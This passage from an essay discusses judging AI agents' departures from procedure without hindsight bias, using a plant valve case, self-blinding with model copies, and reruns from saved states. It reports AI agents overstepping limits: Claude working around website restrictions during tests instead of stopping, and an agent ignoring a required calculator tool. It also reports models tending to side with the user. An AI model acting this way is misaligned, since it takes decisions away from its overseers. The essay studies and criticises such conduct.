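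Four configurations, using GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings, gave estimates slightly lower than those made without the outcome. They may have overcorrected, but Jhang does not identify a cause. Fischhoff's students, who received a similar instruction in 1975, still gave estimates that were 9.2 points too high.

Jhang also asked for the same retrospective prediction without the instruction to ignore the outcome. This raised Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.93 points and Gemini's, at the higher setting, by 0.85. These increases are relative to the instructed estimates, which were already too low. For Sonnet, the upper confidence bound on the instructed shift was −1.84 points, so its estimates without the instruction were probably no more than about two points above those it made in foresight:

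3.93 − 1.84 = 2.09

For these models and questions, hindsight bias was small even without a warning. However, the situations came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, and nobody in them was being judged. A model could estimate the chance of a stuck gauge fairly and still rate the operator more harshly because the vent line broke. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models comparing clinical timelines showed shifts consistent with hindsight bias.

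A model can also have learned an outcome in training, even if nobody includes it in the case file. *HindsightBench* (2026) deals with models that reason about dated decisions, such as trading in September 2008, and may draw on what they learned about later events. It cites earlier research that found this advantage persists even when researchers remove the names. An AI reviewer given the file on Flight 1549 up to the bird strike would very likely recognise the flight. The outcome is much easier to hide when a plant incident never reached the news or happened after the model's training.

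When a biasing fact can be hidden, a language model, unlike a person, can put the question to a fresh copy of itself without including that fact. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave models a tool for doing this. The model removes the fact, sends the rest to the copy and reads its answer. Because the copy never receives the fact, it does not have to simulate ignorance of it.

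One study tested whether GPT-4.1 and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could disregard a person's race and gender in 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Telling the models to answer as if they did not know these facts moved their answers further from those they gave when the facts were left out. For GPT-4.1, the average distance grew from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale, where each increase of about 0.7 doubles the odds of a yes. When the models could see the answer of a copy that had not been given these facts, they mostly adopted it, and race and gender no longer had a significant effect.

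The models were less reliable when they had to do the blinding themselves. Even when told to disregard race and gender, they queried a copy in at most 35 per cent of cases, and they sometimes left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. They could also reject the copy's answer. In a second test, on disputes between the user and someone else, GPT-4.1 accepted that answer 83 per cent of the time when it favoured the user and 76 per cent when it did not.

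Jhang's models could disregard an outcome when instructed to, whereas Christian and Mazor's could not disregard a person's race. Jhang's models were also much newer, so it is unclear whether the model or the kind of fact made the difference. Either way, a plant can use blinded copies for a two-stage review, in which one copy judges the conduct from a file the plant has prepared, and the plant then gives the outcome to a second copy.

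The second copy should probably not see the first one's score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how information about earlier evaluations affects AI judges. In the one case where the researchers tried remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect.

Researchers could also use blinded copies to test a model for outcome bias directly and easily. They could give fresh copies of one model the valve case with the odds stated, telling some that it ended in damage, others that it ended safely, and the rest nothing about the outcome. Comparing the ratings would show whether the model rates the operator lower after a bad outcome, higher after a good one, or both. A person can read the case for the first time only once, so experiments on people mostly measure the average bias of a group. With fresh copies of a model, researchers can measure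 the bias of a single judge in a single case.

### Oversight and departures that turn out well

Even an unbiased reviewer needs a standard for how much an agent may decide for itself. Anthropic addressed this in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which introduces a document it uses to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

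A departure that undermines oversight is therefore a fault even if it turns out well. One good result is weak evidence that the agent's judgement can be trusted, just as one success did little to clear the valve operator of recklessness. A model with subtly flawed values would also produce good results most of the time. Its supervisors could not detect the flaw from those results, so they would be relying on luck if they relaxed their control after each success.

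The argument is stronger for AI systems because many copies of a model may make the same choice. An operator who is right only 80 per cent of the time when opening the valve has an 11.2 per cent risk of causing damage, compared with a 10 per cent risk from waiting. Staff at one plant might never notice the difference. But if copies of a model opened the valve 100,000 times with the same accuracy, they would cause about 11,200 cases of damage, compared with 10,000 if they had waited. The copies would also tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances, whereas one human operator might catch what another had missed.

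But running many copies of an agent multiplies harmful compliance too. Suppose the procedure tells the agent never to open the valve until the second gauge agrees with the first, and a technician has removed the second gauge for repair. The rule plainly no longer works, because the agent would wait for a reading that cannot come while the pressure climbs. If the developers have trained it to comply regardless, every copy in that situation will let the vessel burst. An obedient agent can also repeat the mistake of the workers on Piper Alpha who gathered where the emergency procedure sent them.

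Many departures by AI systems leave oversight intact. Sharma and colleagues recorded 11 instances in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did arithmetic itself when its instructions required a calculator tool. They ask whether such disobedience is a feature or a bug, since the agent may save time and still get the right answer. In their example, the model correctly added $248 and $259, and anyone can check the sum in the trace. An agent that gets around an access restriction, by contrast, takes a decision away from the people who were supposed to make it. Sharma and colleagues recommend that developers state which instructions are mandatory and which are only advice.

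An agent can often stop and ask a human, which also weakens the case for departing. A customer's booking can usually be left for an hour until someone answers, but the pressure in the vessel must be relieved sooner. The US nuclear and aviation rules allow departures only when an emergency needs immediate action, and a plant could give its agent a similar exception. The agent would first try to reach a senior operator. If nobody answered in time, it could open the valve, provided it sounded a warning and recorded its evidence. This would preserve most of the predictability that colleagues rely on, because they would know when to expect a departure.

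Anthropic has treated departures as faults when they did little harm. It reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension is consistent with judging the conduct by what could have followed, since a similar workaround on another website might have done more damage. However, it was a precaution and does not show how much fault Anthropic found in any single action.

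A developer who decides that an AI agent acted badly will usually retrain or restrict it, and has no need to punish it. What the agent deserves therefore matters less than it does for a human operator, but judging its decision accurately matters just as much. Training the agent on outcomes alone would discourage sound departures that happen to fail and encourage reckless ones that happen to succeed.

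### Rerunning an agent from a saved state

Repeated runs show how much an agent's results can vary by chance. When Cao and colleagues ran every task four times, GPT-5 completed 74 per cent of the airline tasks at least once, but only 44 per cent all four times. The same agent, with the same instructions, therefore had both successes and failures on 30 per cent of the tasks.

Those runs started at the beginning of the task. To study one departure, engineers could save the state of the agent and its surroundings just before it departed from procedure, then restart from there many times. They would make half of the copies open the valve and the other half wait, and count how often each choice ended in damage. Investigators cannot do this with human operators. Those who studied Flight 1549 could put other pilots in a simulator, but they could not return Sullenberger to the moment of the bird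 strike with no memory of the landing.

Ghafouri changed single steps in saved runs and, when the changed step was a request for data, sent it to a fresh server to get a real response. But the agents did not continue from the changed step, and the server never carried out their orders, so the experiment could not show what would have happened next.

In rerunning the valve case, engineers should restore what the agent had seen but vary what it could not see. If they restored everything exactly, a gauge that had stuck would be stuck in every rerun, although the agent could not have known that, and the reruns would give the wrong answer. If such readings are right 95 per cent of the time, the gauge should work in 95 per cent of the reruns and be stuck in 5 per cent. About 5.8 per cent of the early openings would then end in damage, as in the earlier calculation.

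The 95 per cent figure still has to come from maintenance records, because rerunning the agent doesn't show how often real gauges stick. The reruns can measure what happens after the choice, including how well the agent notices a mistake and recovers from it.

They also have to be numerous. Suppose the true risks are 5.8 per cent for opening the valve and 10 per cent for waiting. With n runs of each, the standard error of the measured difference is:

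√((0.058 × 0.942 + 0.10 × 0.90) / n)

With 100 runs of each, this is 3.8 percentage points, almost as large as the 4.2-point difference. With 1,000 runs, it falls to 1.2 points, which is small enough to show that opening the valve is safer. Measuring the risk of a rare disaster takes many more runs. Even if 30,000 runs all ended safely, the risk could still be as high as one in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

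Reruns are only as reliable as the simulation. Cao and colleagues found that the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation too early, which changed the result for reasons unrelated to the agent. Engineers cannot reset a real website, or a person who has already read the agent's message. They also need to keep the exact model and its settings. *HindsightBench* reports that its main measure was unstable when the same model ran at a different numerical precision, so a rerun on altered software may in effect test a different agent.

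An agent can choose badly even when the measured risk is low, because it may have opened the valve for a bad reason in a situation where opening happened to be safe. Only the trace can show what evidence the agent had. If waiting was safer in the reruns but the agent's evidence reasonably favoured opening, the fault may lie in the information it received from the plant.

Engineers can also rerun departures that ended well, which an accident investigation would not examine. Suppose an agent opened the valve and saved the vessel, but its evidence was so weak that opening the valve leads to damage in 220 of 1,000 reruns, while waiting leads to damage in 100. Its developers would know that it had been lucky, and could correct it before another copy made the same choice at another plant.
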